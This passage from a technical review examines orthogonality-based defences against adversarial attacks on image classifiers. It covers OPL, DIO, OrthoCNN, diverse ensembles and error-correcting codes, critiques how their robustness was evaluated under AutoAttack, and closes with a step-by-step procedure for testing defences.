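| Search for the smallest perturbation | 0.00 | 44.06 |
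| Square Attack (no gradients) | 35.82 | 49.73 |
| All four combined | 0.00 | 43.48 |
| Originally reported | 31.4 | 55.0 |

The clean-trained network has no measurable robustness left. The adversarially trained one keeps 43.48%, matching its figure on the RobustBench leaderboard. But Xu and colleagues got nearly as much, 42.99%, with ordinary PGD-AT, so most of the adversarially trained network's robustness probably comes from training on attacked images.

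Xu and colleagues claim that their clean-trained network beats MMC under PGD, but they compare its 78.85% accuracy with the 55.00% reported for an *adversarially trained* MMC network. Under AutoAttack, their network's accuracy is 0.00% and the MMC network's is 43.48%. When the training method is the same, orthogonal and simplex vectors give almost equal accuracy under AutoAttack. Both clean-trained networks fall to zero, and the adversarially trained ones reach 43.64% (orthogonal, α = 0.2) and 43.48% (simplex).

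### What remains with adversarial training

At α = 0.15, the orthogonal network has 44.15% accuracy under AutoAttack, 1.16 points more than PGD-AT, and its clean accuracy is a point higher. Both networks' robust accuracies are far below the current best of about 74%, but that result used far more training data. The lead is smaller in the ℓ2 norm, with 53.48% against 53.31% under AutoAttack. At a perturbation size of 16/255, TRADES is ahead with 14.49% against 12.31%, although TRADES's clean accuracy is over six points lower.

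At the larger budget of 16/255, the orthogonal network leads PGD-AT by 8.2 points under 20-step PGD but by only 1.4 under AutoAttack. Some masking may therefore remain even after adversarial training.

A lead of 1.16 points is also hard to distinguish from chance. With 10,000 test images, each figure has a sampling error of about half a point, and results also vary between training runs. When Xu and colleagues changed the length s of the class vectors, accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.48% at s = 11, 40.06% at s = 12 and 43.68% at s = 13. The drop at s = 12 is unlikely to be a real effect of s, since it disappears at s = 13. Unless the 40.06% is a misprint, a single run can probably come out more than three points low.

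The weight α has a clearer effect:

| α | Clean | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 8/255 | AutoAttack, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 78.48 | 43.89 | 52.56 |
| 0.05 | 78.43 | 44.41 | 52.52 |
| 0.15 | 80.43 | 44.15 | 53.48 |
| 0.2 | 81.21 | 43.64 | 53.54 |
| 0.3 | 81.70 | 41.42 | 52.27 |
| 0.4 | 80.74 | 39.37 | 52.21 |
| 0.5 | 81.84 | 36.43 | 51.52 |

Raising α from 0.05 to 0.5 adds 3.4 points of clean accuracy but lowers ℓ∞ robustness by 8 points. From 0.3 upwards, which is still within the recommended range, the network is less robust than plain PGD-AT. An α of 0.2 looks like the best compromise, since it beats PGD-AT by 1.8 points on clean images and 0.65 points under AutoAttack.

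They repeated the comparison on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, with a small convolutional network and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps | DeepFool | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.82 | 2.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FGSM-AT | 91.94 | 96.34 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| PGD-AT | 77.76 | 70.55 | 61.97 | 64.04 | 45.99 |
| ALP | 83.08 | 68.21 | 61.40 | 56.35 | 24.25 |
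| TRADES, 1/λ = 1 | 86.06 | 67.89 | 58.07 | 56.13 | 29.61 |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 78.05 | 62.49 | 56.36 | 54.91 | 34.22 |
| Orthogonal, α = 1 | 92.56 | 88.44 | 34.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal, α = 0.3 | 78.80 | 69.71 | 62.20 | 63.28 | 48.35 |

The adversarially trained orthogonal network again has the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, by 2.36 points. The clean-trained one again falls to zero, here under DeepFool alone. PGD also reduces FGSM-AT to zero, but it overstates the robustness of every other defence in this table, by 37 points for ALP. Little of the robustness carries over to another norm. At an ℓ2 budget of 2, the α = 0.3 network has 68.41% accuracy under PGD and 43.55% under C&W, but only 4.20% under AutoAttack, compared with 0.19% for PGD-AT.

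### A test procedure

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, describe even robustness to small perturbations as a largely unsolved "toy" problem and say many evaluations of defences lack rigour. The checks below are listed roughly in order of increasing effort. Passing them doesn't prove a defence works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that a useless defence could satisfy its whole checklist, and that some of the strongest defences don't satisfy every item.

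The tester should use several attacks that differ in kind and in the loss they use, as AutoAttack does. For a sound defence the results are usually fairly close. On CIFAR-10, for example, PGD-AT kept between 43% and 49% accuracy under the three attacks at 8/255. A spread from 78.68% to 0.00% means that some of the attacks are failing. No single attack is reliable enough. Across the deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested, PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy as much as 89 points higher than the best attack did, on the clean-trained MMC network. Even their most dependable attack once left it 11.9 points higher.

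The attack must also have enough steps. If doubling the number of steps noticeably lowers accuracy, the original attack stopped too early. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a small study on FashionMNIST, adversarially trained networks with clearly different robust accuracies had similar loss curves during the attack, so a smooth loss curve is not evidence of robustness.

Sometimes an attack fails because of errors in its software. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks, allowing each attack the same maximum number of passes through the network. They scored each attack by how close its results came to the best results of all the attacks combined, over a range of perturbation sizes. The self-adjusting PGD used in AutoAttack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Running an attack first on an undefended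 network, where it should succeed almost every time, would catch the worst of these errors.

**Attacks without gradients.** An attack that sees only a network's output scores should do worse than one that also uses gradients. A standard adversarially trained network kept 53.10% accuracy under Square Attack, which uses only scores, and 44.75% under PGD, which uses gradients. The clean-trained MMC network showed the reverse, with 35.82% under Square Attack and 89.48% under PGD. A gradient-free attack also needs enough tries. Croce and Hein tested a defence whose activation function makes the network's output jump, and its accuracy under Square Attack was 20.44%. In a longer run with more tries and restarts, accuracy was 8.0% on 500 images.

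*Keep It Real* (2025) reports contrasting results for defences that compress an image before classifying it. One did well against attacks that used its own gradients but failed against black-box attacks and attacks that used a substitute's gradients, which is the usual sign of gradient masking. Against another, attacks that used the true gradients were the strongest or a close second, as expected when a defence doesn't hide its gradients.

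A larger attack budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so accuracy should never rise as the budget grows. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for voting data, one attack did not get steadily stronger as the budget grew. Several of the networks gave such confident outputs that their gradients rounded to zero.

Accuracy should also fall to the level of guessing as the budget grows, which is 10% for ten equally common classes. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Tramèr and colleagues took a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at this budget as a telltale sign of masking in an ensemble defence that they later broke. The curve of accuracy against budget is reliable only if the attack is strong. Xu and colleagues plot theirs using PGD with ten steps, a type of attack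 that overstates the robustness of their networks at larger budgets.

Tramèr and colleagues tailor each attack to the defence. They first read the paper and the code, looking for reasons why existing attacks might fail, and test each suspicion with a small experiment. They then choose a loss for which a higher value always means a stronger attack, pick a search method, and repeat the process as they learn more. They keep the attack as simple as they can because simple attacks are easier to debug. All the tools they needed already existed. Earlier evaluations were often weak because they reused an attack from another defence without adapting it enough.

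A defence fails at this stage if its accuracy drops well below the level measured with AutoAttack, as it did for Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which fell from 61.8% to 11.3%. Xu and colleagues report no attack designed for their network. The MMC result suggests a starting point for one, because MMC and their network classify in nearly the same way.

Automation has advanced since Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) has language-model agents attack 51 implementations of published defences. Its final version reports that the agents together broke 37% of the real-world defences and 87% of a set rewritten as exercises. Those agents used models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably break more. A failed automated attack is still weak evidence that a defence is robust, and *Auto-ART* (2026),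 a literature review, finds no single procedure that covers deterministic, randomised and multimodal systems.

**A matched baseline.** The last check is whether the new component improves on adversarial training with the same network, data and computing time. Network size alone can make a large difference. TRADES reaches 53.08% under AutoAttack with the much larger network that Croce and Hein tested, but 40.78% with the ResNet32 of Xu and colleagues, at practically the same perturbation budget. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* reports that most proposed improvements to adversarial training help less than stopping the training early, and that published methods differ widely in basic settings such as the training schedule. A gain doesn't come from the defence if it disappears once these settings match, or if it is no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

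Xu and colleagues trained their baselines with the default settings from the original papers, but trained their own network with a different schedule. Their network also uses a different activation function and loss, so we can't tell from the table how much of the 1.16 points comes from orthogonality. A direct test would change only the class vectors, replacing the orthogonal ones with random or learned vectors of the same length, and repeat each training run several times.

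## Adding orthogonality of features to adversarial training

Some defences train the output layer without constraints and change the loss or the architecture to move the features of different classes apart. Most are added to adversarial training. Their reported gains in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 are usually one to five points under AutoAttack, and part of that may come from better training settings or from attacks that failed. Larger networks and generated training images have raised robust accuracy much more.

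### Separating features at several depths

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, gave each class a learned centre c and added this loss to cross-entropy for an image with features f and correct class y:

‖f − c_y‖ − (1/(K − 1)) · Σ_{j≠y} ( ‖f − c_j‖ + ‖c_y − c_j‖ )

The first term of the loss pulls features towards the centre of their own class. The other terms push them away from the wrong centres and push the centres apart. The loss separates classes by distance and doesn't require orthogonality. Mustafa and colleagues applied it at three depths of a 110-layer network. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, they measured 27.2% accuracy under PGD without adversarial training and 46.7% with it.

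They also checked for the usual signs of gradient masking and found none. An attack on the combined training loss lowered the 46.7% only to 44.75%.

Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on a network of this type with a reported robust accuracy of 32.32%, and its accuracy fell to 0.28%. PGD with the ordinary cross-entropy loss and 100 steps of self-adjusting size alone reduced it to 8.16%. The original attack had taken ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. Such an attack often can't reach the opposite edge of the allowed set from a random starting point. The reported 32.32% suggests that the network they tested was not the adversarially trained version, so the 0.28% may not apply to that version.

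### Orthogonal Projection Loss

Ranasinghe, Naseer and colleagues (2021), in *Orthogonal Projection Loss*, replaced distances with angles. Their loss (OPL) compares the features of all the images in a training batch, using the cosine of the angle between each pair. Let s be the average cosine over pairs from the same class and d the average over pairs from different classes. Then

L_OPL = (1 − s) + γ·|d|

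and the network minimises cross-entropy plus λ·L_OPL. The first term draws each class together, the second makes different classes orthogonal, and γ sets the balance between them.

Take a batch of four images with two features each:

| Image | Class | Features | Scaled to length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | cat | (4, 3) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| C | dog | (0, 3) | (0, 1) |
| D | dog | (−3, 4) | (−0.6, 0.8) |

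The two same-class pairs, AB and CD, both have a cosine of 0.8, so s = 0.8. The cosines of the mixed pairs are 0 for AC, −0.6 for AD, 0.6 for BC and 0 for BD. They average to zero, so with γ = 1 the loss is 0.2 + 0 = 0.2.

The formula therefore treats cats and dogs as orthogonal, although B and C are only 53° apart. Ranasinghe and colleagues' pseudocode avoids this by taking the absolute value of each cosine before averaging. The second term is then (0 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0)/4 = 0.3, and the loss is 0.5. This version of the loss reaches zero only when each class lies along a single direction and all those directions are at right angles to each other.

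Ranasinghe and colleagues prefer right angles to the widest possible angles because a right-angle target doesn't depend on which classes are in the batch. They also argue that wider angles would impose a negative correlation between classes that the labels don't imply. For ten classes, the two angles differ by only about six degrees.

They applied the loss to the features of attacked images in three adversarial training schemes: the standard one, one that starts from a pre-trained network, and MART, which adds a term to the usual loss. The table gives accuracy in percent under AutoAttack:

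| Dataset | Scheme | Without OPL | With OPL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 44.04 | 49.15 | 5.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 54.10 | 56.23 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pre-trained | 54.92 | 55.73 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 20.60 | 23.01 | 2.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 23.40 | 25.74 | 2.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | Pre-trained | 28.42 | 30.05 | 1.63 |

(Ranasinghe and colleagues give the MART gain on CIFAR-10 as 2.2 points, but their own figures differ by 2.13.)

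The gain shrinks on both datasets as the baseline gets stronger. The most likely reason is that the weakest baseline was out of date. Its clean accuracy of 87.14% and robust accuracy of 44.04% match, to the second decimal, what Croce and Hein measured on the original 2018 network. The pre-trained CIFAR-10 baseline matches their figures just as exactly. Ranasinghe and colleagues therefore almost certainly copied these numbers and trained only the OPL versions themselves.

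Training practice had improved in the meantime. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Orthogonal Diversity*, used standard adversarial training to train a WideResNet-34-10, the same architecture as the 44.04% network. They got 49.96% from the best checkpoint and 45.88% from the last one. The first figure exceeds the 49.15% with OPL, so newer training settings could account for the whole 5.11-point gain.

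OPL may also have less room to improve stronger schemes, since standard adversarial training already tends to arrange the features of training images in a nearly orthogonal simplex. Three baselines per dataset are too few to separate the two explanations, and the smallest gain, 0.81 points, is hard to distinguish from chance.

### Several orthogonal heads on one encoder

Fang and colleagues made the output layers orthogonal to one another. Their design, DIO, attaches L separate output layers, or heads, to one encoder, usually ten. Every head learns to classify the same features, and for each prediction the network picks one head at random. The training loss is

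Σᵢ CE(hᵢ) + α · Σ_{i≠j} ⟨hᵢ, hⱼ⟩² + β · L_d

CE(hᵢ) is the cross-entropy of head i, and ⟨hᵢ, hⱼ⟩ is the inner product of the weight matrices of heads i and j, each flattened into a vector. The last term, L_d, penalises a head when a correctly classified image has too small a margin.

The orthogonality term is a weak requirement. Fang and colleagues point out that random vectors in high dimensions are already nearly orthogonal, which is why they added L_d. Orthogonal heads can also make identical predictions. With one feature z and two classes, the heads with weights (2, 1) and (1, −2) are orthogonal because 2·1 + 1·(−2) = 0. Yet both predict the first class when z is positive and the second when it is negative.

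They added DIO to five adversarial training schemes on CIFAR-10, using an 18-layer network and the larger WideResNet-34-10. Besides standard training and TRADES, the schemes were AWP, which also perturbs the weights, LBGAT, which uses a clean-trained network as a guide, and GAIRAT, which gives more weight to images near a class boundary. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, at 8/255:

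| Scheme | 18-layer, PGD | 18-layer, AutoAttack | WideResNet, PGD | WideResNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.31 | +2.02 | +1.70 | +2.09 |
| TRADES | +0.02 | +1.21 | −0.15 | +0.40 |
| AWP | −0.05 | +1.84 | +1.58 | +3.19 |
| LBGAT | +0.20 | +0.93 | +1.12 | +1.26 |
| GAIRAT | +3.06 | +8.64 | +5.98 | +9.45 |

The gain is larger under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD in every row, which the random choice of head may explain. AutoAttack's versions of PGD adjust their step size according to whether the loss is improving, and Square Attack keeps a change only if it improves the attack's score. Both comparisons become unreliable when each output may come from a different head. When Fang and colleagues added DIO to the 18-layer network with standard training, its accuracy under Square Attack rose from 72.42% to 81.85%. Its accuracy without any attack was 82.75%, so Square Attack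 lowered it by only 0.90 percentage points.

Randomness in defences has inflated reported robustness before. Croce and Hein tested six randomised CIFAR-10 networks with perturbations of up to 8/255 and found robust accuracies 5.9 to 37.7 percentage points lower than reported.

Fang and colleagues tried to rule this out with two tests. One averaged the loss over all the heads at each PGD step, and the other attacked each head separately. Accuracy barely changed. But both tests used PGD with cross-entropy, which can be much weaker than AutoAttack. The GAIRAT version with 40 heads kept about 67% accuracy in these tests, although AutoAttack had already reduced it to about 50% despite the randomness. A better test would fix one head and run AutoAttack on it, since the encoder with a single head is an ordinary network with no random parts.

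### Sending the perturbation into the null space

Bifis and Psarakis (2025), in *OrthoCNN*, tried to make convolutional layers insensitive to an attacker's changes. A convolutional layer multiplies each small patch of its input by a matrix K. The null space of K contains every vector that K maps to zero, so changes in that space have no effect on the output. Bifis and Psarakis call the directions orthogonal to the null space the range space.

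They split the attacked features into a multiple of the clean features z and a remainder v at right angles to z:

z′ = (1 + μ)z + v

Training then penalises any part of v in the range space and any part of z in the null space. If both penalties reach zero, Kz′ = (1 + μ)Kz. Finally, the layer scales its output to unit length, which removes the factor 1 + μ if that factor is positive.

For example, let K drop the third of three coordinates. Clean features (3, 4, 0) become (3, 4). Attacked features (3.3, 4.4, 0.5), for which μ = 0.1 and v = (0, 0, 0.5), become (3.3, 4.4). Both outputs equal (0.6, 0.8) when divided by their lengths.

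But the conditions can't hold for every attack, because the clean features of every class have to lie in the range space. If an attacker moves a cat's features to where a dog's would be, the change is the difference between two vectors in the range space and so also lies in it. The layer can't remove that change without also losing the difference between cats and dogs. The method can therefore remove only changes that don't resemble another class, which are less dangerous.

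Bifis and Psarakis tested two constrained layers in front of a small 10-layer network, using only MNIST and FashionMNIST. They trained both the baseline and the constrained network on PGD attacks. These are their FashionMNIST results, with PGD at a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Adversarial training | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.16 | 90.40 |
| PGD | 81.20 | 83.62 |
| Self-adjusting PGD | 82.80 | 88.12 |
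| Search for the smallest perturbation | 82.64 | 90.24 |
| Square Attack | 87.06 | 90.38 |

The reported gain averages about 3.5 points over twelve attacks, but the largest gains come from attacks that barely worked on the constrained network. That network lost 0.16 points to the attack that searches for the smallest perturbation and 0.02 to Square Attack, whereas it lost almost seven to plain PGD.

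The MNIST results show a similar reversal. Self-adjusting PGD was stronger than plain PGD on the baseline, reducing accuracy to 92.03% rather than 95.81%, but weaker on the constrained network, where accuracy was 98.26% rather than 96.96%. This could be a sign of gradient masking, or the attacks may have needed more steps or different settings. Until the networks are tested with a stronger attack, the FashionMNIST results support at most the 2.4-point gain under PGD, and even that could shrink.

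### Isolating the effect of orthogonality

An ablation removes one component of a method to measure its effect. To isolate the effect of orthogonality, the two networks being compared must differ only in the weight on the orthogonality term.

OPL adds no parameters, so a larger network can't explain its gains. But it both pulls features of the same class together and makes features of different classes orthogonal. Separating these effects requires an ablation that sets γ, the weight on orthogonality, to 0 and keeps λ the same, which leaves only the clustering. Ranasinghe and colleagues tried γ at 0.5, 1 and 2 in CIFAR-100 training without attacks. For each of the five values of λ they tried, accuracy was lowest at γ = 2, and for four of them it was highest at γ = 0.5. More weight on orthogonality did not help there, so clustering may account for much of OPL's gains.

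The ablation of DIO doesn't isolate the effect of the orthogonality term. Fang and colleagues' version without the term has one head instead of ten, so it also removes the random choice between heads. It changes the encoder's training too, because the loss adds up the cross-entropies of all the heads. Ten heads can therefore send the encoder a gradient up to ten times as large, much like a higher learning rate. The right comparison would keep all ten heads and set α = 0. They also measured the effect only with the one-step FGSM attack, on networks trained without adversarial images.

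OrthoCNN comes closest to a clean comparison. Bifis and Psarakis say that their two networks had the same architecture and training conditions and differed only in the constraints. The weak point of this comparison is the attacks.

None of these comparisons would show whether right angles in particular matter. A researcher could test this by replacing OPL's target cosine of 0 with other values, such as 0.2 or the simplex's −1/9 for ten classes, and retraining several times with each. If the results were the same, the benefit would come from separating the classes in general.

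### Scale and generated data

The best-known method for raising robust accuracy does not use an orthogonality term. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a very large network, a WideResNet-94-16, with TRADES and ten-step PGD attacks. Their training data included 300 million different images from generative models. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, compared with a previous best of 71.07% under attack.

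In April 2026 this was still the highest figure on the RobustBench leaderboard for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024, so it may lack better results published since then. None of its ten highest entries mentions orthogonality in its title or description. On CIFAR-100, the highest entry on RobustBench has 42.66%, compared with 30.05% for the best OPL network.

Much of that lead comes from network size, but generated data seems to help small networks too. The best DIO result with the 18-layer network was 50.53%, using AWP. RobustBench lists a network with the same architecture that reached 58.50% with 100 million generated images. Other training settings also differed, but the eight-point gap is several times larger than most gains from DIO.

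Scaling also has limits. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the robust accuracy of networks that varied in size and in the amount and quality of their training data, and the curves level off near 90%. Reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, whereas their best network used somewhat over 10²¹.

Part of the remaining error comes from the benchmark. Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and GPT-4 look at the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had misclassified. From the answers, they judged that 727 of the images no longer showed a recognisable example of the labelled class. The network's robust accuracy would be 79.49% if these images were excluded.

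An orthogonality term could in principle be added to training with this much data, since OPL and DIO both work alongside ordinary adversarial training. But the strongest CIFAR-10 baseline in their experiments had a robust accuracy of 54.92%, so the results provide little evidence of how the term would affect a network that already exceeds 70%.

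## Making the gradients of different models orthogonal

Some defences use several models and make their loss gradients orthogonal, so that a change crafted against one model has little effect on another. This can greatly reduce the success of attackers who have to craft their changes on a model of their own. Attackers who can see every model have defeated most of these defences.

### Transfer attacks and the angle between gradients

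In the black-box setting, an attacker can't see a network's weights and so can't compute its gradients. The attacker can instead use a transfer attack, which means training a substitute model, running PGD on it and sending the resulting images to the target. This works because adversarial examples for one model often fool others, especially models with a similar architecture. In *LOTOS*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) measure this with the transfer rate. Among the images that both models classify correctly and whose adversarial versions fool the substitute, this is the share whose adversarial versions also fool the target.

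Suppose the attacker takes an ℓ2 step of length ε along the gradient of the substitute's loss. To a first approximation, the target's loss changes by

ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where g is the gradient of the target's loss and θ is the angle between the two gradients. If ε = 0.5 and g has length 2, the loss rises by 1 when the gradients point the same way, by 0.5 when they are 60° apart, and not at all when they are orthogonal.

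This protection can fail because of curvature. The formula treats the target's gradient as constant, but it changes along the step. If it changes by at most β per unit of distance, the formula can be wrong by up to βε²/2. With β = 8 and ε = 0.5, the error can be as large as 1, which equals the whole effect of an aligned gradient.

An attacker can also choose a direction that harms both models. If the two gradients have length one and are orthogonal, a step of length ε along the diagonal between them raises each loss by ε/√2, which is 71% of the largest increase possible with a step of that length. For two gradients at an angle θ, the share is √((1 + cos θ)/2). For N orthogonal gradients it is 1/√N, which is still 45% for five models, and the attacker may need to fool only a majority of them.

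Making two models' gradients orthogonal doesn't necessarily remove the first-order effect that an ℓ∞ attack on one model has on the other, because the attack follows the sign of the gradient. For example, the gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 3) are orthogonal, but the sign of the first is (1, 1). A step of ε in both coordinates raises the second model's loss by 2ε, half of the largest possible rise of 4ε. Most of the experiments below use ℓ∞ attacks.

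### One model orthogonal to another

In *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary reference network and froze it. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, adding to its loss λ times the average cosine between the two networks' gradients. As written, this term is lower for opposite gradients than for orthogonal ones, but at λ = 30 the cosines ended up close to zero.

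They tested the networks on 1,000 correctly classified images, using attacks crafted on an ordinary network. The last column gives the reduction in the share of images fooled, compared with an ordinary network retrained from a new starting point. The attack uses multiple steps and momentum, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05.

| CIFAR-10 network | Cosine, ordinary | Cosine, orthogonal | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, orthogonal | Reduction in images fooled (points) |
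|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 0.383 | 0.007 | 90.5 | 86.2 | 55.8 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.134 | 0.002 | 91.4 | 88.0 | 22.4 |
| ResNet-32 | 0.151 | 0.003 | 92.5 | 87.0 | 17.4 |

The improvement is large, but PGD images at the same budget still fooled the orthogonal ResNet-20 69.3% of the time. The gradients of the ordinary ResNet-20s were already about 82° apart, so by the formula above, making them fully orthogonal lowers the share available to a joint attack only from 75% to 71%. Jalwana and colleagues suspect that the ResNets did worse than VGG-11 because their skip connections, which let signals bypass layers, help attacks transfer. Another possible reason is that the VGG-11 gradients were much more similar to begin with.

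On ImageNet, training an orthogonal VGG-16 took about 70 hours, compared with about three for an ordinary one. Accuracy on clean images fell from 58.05% to 55.01% at λ = 30. The orthogonal network resisted adversarial images crafted on three other architectures better than an ordinary VGG-16 did. Attacks from other architectures are a more realistic test, because an attacker won't usually have the defender's reference model.

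Jalwana and colleagues also report outperforming four defences that clean up the input, such as JPEG compression. That comparison looks uneven, because the other defences seem to protect the same network the attack was crafted on, while the orthogonal network is tested on images crafted on a different one. Jalwana and colleagues report no white-box attack on the orthogonal networks.

### Ensembles with diverse gradients or outputs

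An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, so an attack has to fool enough of them at once. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, added a gradient alignment loss to the training of five-model ensembles:

log Σ exp(cos θ_ab)

The sum runs over all pairs of models a and b. The loss is a smooth approximation of the largest cosine between any two models' gradients, and is easier to minimise than the maximum itself. The method also had to replace ReLU with a version that has no flat part, because ReLU produced so many zeros in the gradients that training stalled.

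The ideal cosine between the models' gradients is −1 rather than 0. Two models can reach it, but with five models the largest pairwise cosine can't go below −1/4, which it reaches when the gradients point to the corners of a regular simplex. No small step then raises all five losses, although a step can still raise three or four of them.

In their tests, the attacker knew the architecture and training data, and trained a separate five-model ensemble as a substitute. The table shows the lowest accuracy on CIFAR-10 across five transfer attacks, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. Ensemble adversarial training means training on images crafted against a fixed, pre-trained model.

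| Members of the ensemble | Ordinary | Gradient alignment | Ensemble adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional networks | 8.8 | 35.0 | 59.9 | 66.9 |
| ResNet-20s | 8.6 | 50.0 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| Mixed architectures | 10.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 69.2 |

Gradient alignment alone helps a great deal, but less than training on transferred images. Combining the two adds another two to seven points. At a budget of 0.09, the accuracy of the ensembles with gradient alignment alone fell to between 5.6% and 11.7%, which is consistent with the first-order approximation breaking down for larger steps.

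Pang and colleagues, who also designed the simplex output layers, diversify the models' outputs instead. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), they remove the correct class from each model's vector of probabilities and scale the rest to length one. Training rewards the volume that these vectors span, which is largest when they are orthogonal. Since probabilities can't be negative, orthogonality here means that the models assign their remaining probability to different classes. For an image of a cat, one model might give its second-highest probability to "dog" and another to "frog", while both still classify the image as a cat. This constrains the models' outputs on natural images but doesn't directly constrain their gradients.

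The reported accuracy was 48.4% at an ℓ∞ budget of only 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that, at a budget of 0.02, the ensemble appeared to do better than an adversarially trained network, which seemed unlikely. The original attacks had taken just ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%, and raising the number of steps to 250 reduced it to 10%. Three repeats from new starting points reduced it to 7%. They then added an attack that starts from a badly distorted image and moves along the class boundary towards the original, which reduced accuracy to 0% after several repeats.

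### Error-correcting codes

Another kind of ensemble gives each model a different task. Every class has a codeword, a string of +1s and −1s, and each network learns to predict one position in the string. The ensemble picks the class whose codeword agrees best with the networks' answers. Two codewords of length N are orthogonal exactly when they differ in N/2 places. Here is an example with N = 8:

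| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| Dog | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |
| Lorry | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| Ship | + | − | − | + | + | − | − | + |

Any two rows differ in four places, so the ensemble can always correct one wrong answer. But orthogonal codewords don't ensure that the networks fail independently. Networks 2 and 6 have the same task, so a change that fools one will probably fool the other. If both get a cat wrong, cat, dog and ship tie with six matches each. Networks 1 and 5 have nothing to learn, since their correct output is always +.

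Song, Kang and Tay (2021), in *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks*, address this by also making the columns as different as possible. They count a column and its reverse as the same task, because both split the classes the same way.

Verma and Swami proposed such codes as a defence in 2019. According to *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023), they built the codewords from Hadamard matrices and used four networks to produce 16, 32 or 64 bits. They reported 57.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, about 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious of this ensemble because its accuracy was still 40% at a budget of 0.5. They found that the code passed the outputs through a chain of logarithms and squashing functions, which made the gradients numerically unstable. When they removed these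 steps and used a different loss, accuracy fell below 20%. When they targeted each wrong class in turn, with five random starts per class, it fell below 5%.

Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, argued that the networks had failed together because they shared layers. They trained versions in which four, two or no classifiers shared their early layers. These are the lowest accuracies under their ℓ∞ attacks, again at 0.031:

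| Codeword length | Errors the code can correct | Four share layers | Two share layers | None share layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 1.4 | 7.1 | 26.4 |
| 32 | 7 | 3.3 | 11.7 | 25.0 |
| 64 | 15 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 23.6 |

Independence clearly matters, but the different tasks seem to matter too, because the accuracy of an ordinary ensemble of 16 separate networks fell to almost zero. Longer codewords can correct more errors, but they did not help the fully independent ensembles. Philippon and Gagné attribute this to the 16-bit code having the most distinct columns.

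The 26.4% accuracy under attack may still be too high. Standard PGD left 41.1%, and keeping the last successful image instead of the final one lowered this to 26.4%. Standard PGD was therefore finding adversarial examples and then moving past them, possibly because its steps were too large. Philippon and Gagné did not run AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack.

Adversarial training raised the figure to 41.6% when each network trained on attacks against itself, and to 34.2% when all of them trained on attacks against the whole ensemble. Using more attack steps during training raised the 41.6% to 44.2%, with 75.2% accuracy on clean images. Xu and colleagues' single adversarially trained ResNet32 did about as well under the stronger AutoAttack, and better on clean images. The architectures differ, but the ensemble of sixteen coded networks has no obvious advantage over the single network.

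### Smoothness as well as right angles

Yang and colleagues analysed the problem of curvature in *TRS* (2021). They prove that, for an ℓ2 attack aimed at a particular wrong class, the probability of fooling both models is at most

(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / ( m − εB·(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² )

provided that the denominator is positive. Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the two models' average losses on natural images, and m is the smallest loss that either model gives the attacker's chosen class on any natural image. B is an upper limit on the length of the gradients, S is the largest cosine between them for any input, and β again measures how fast they change. The square root is the share available to a joint attack, which is 1 for aligned gradients and 0.71 for orthogonal ones.

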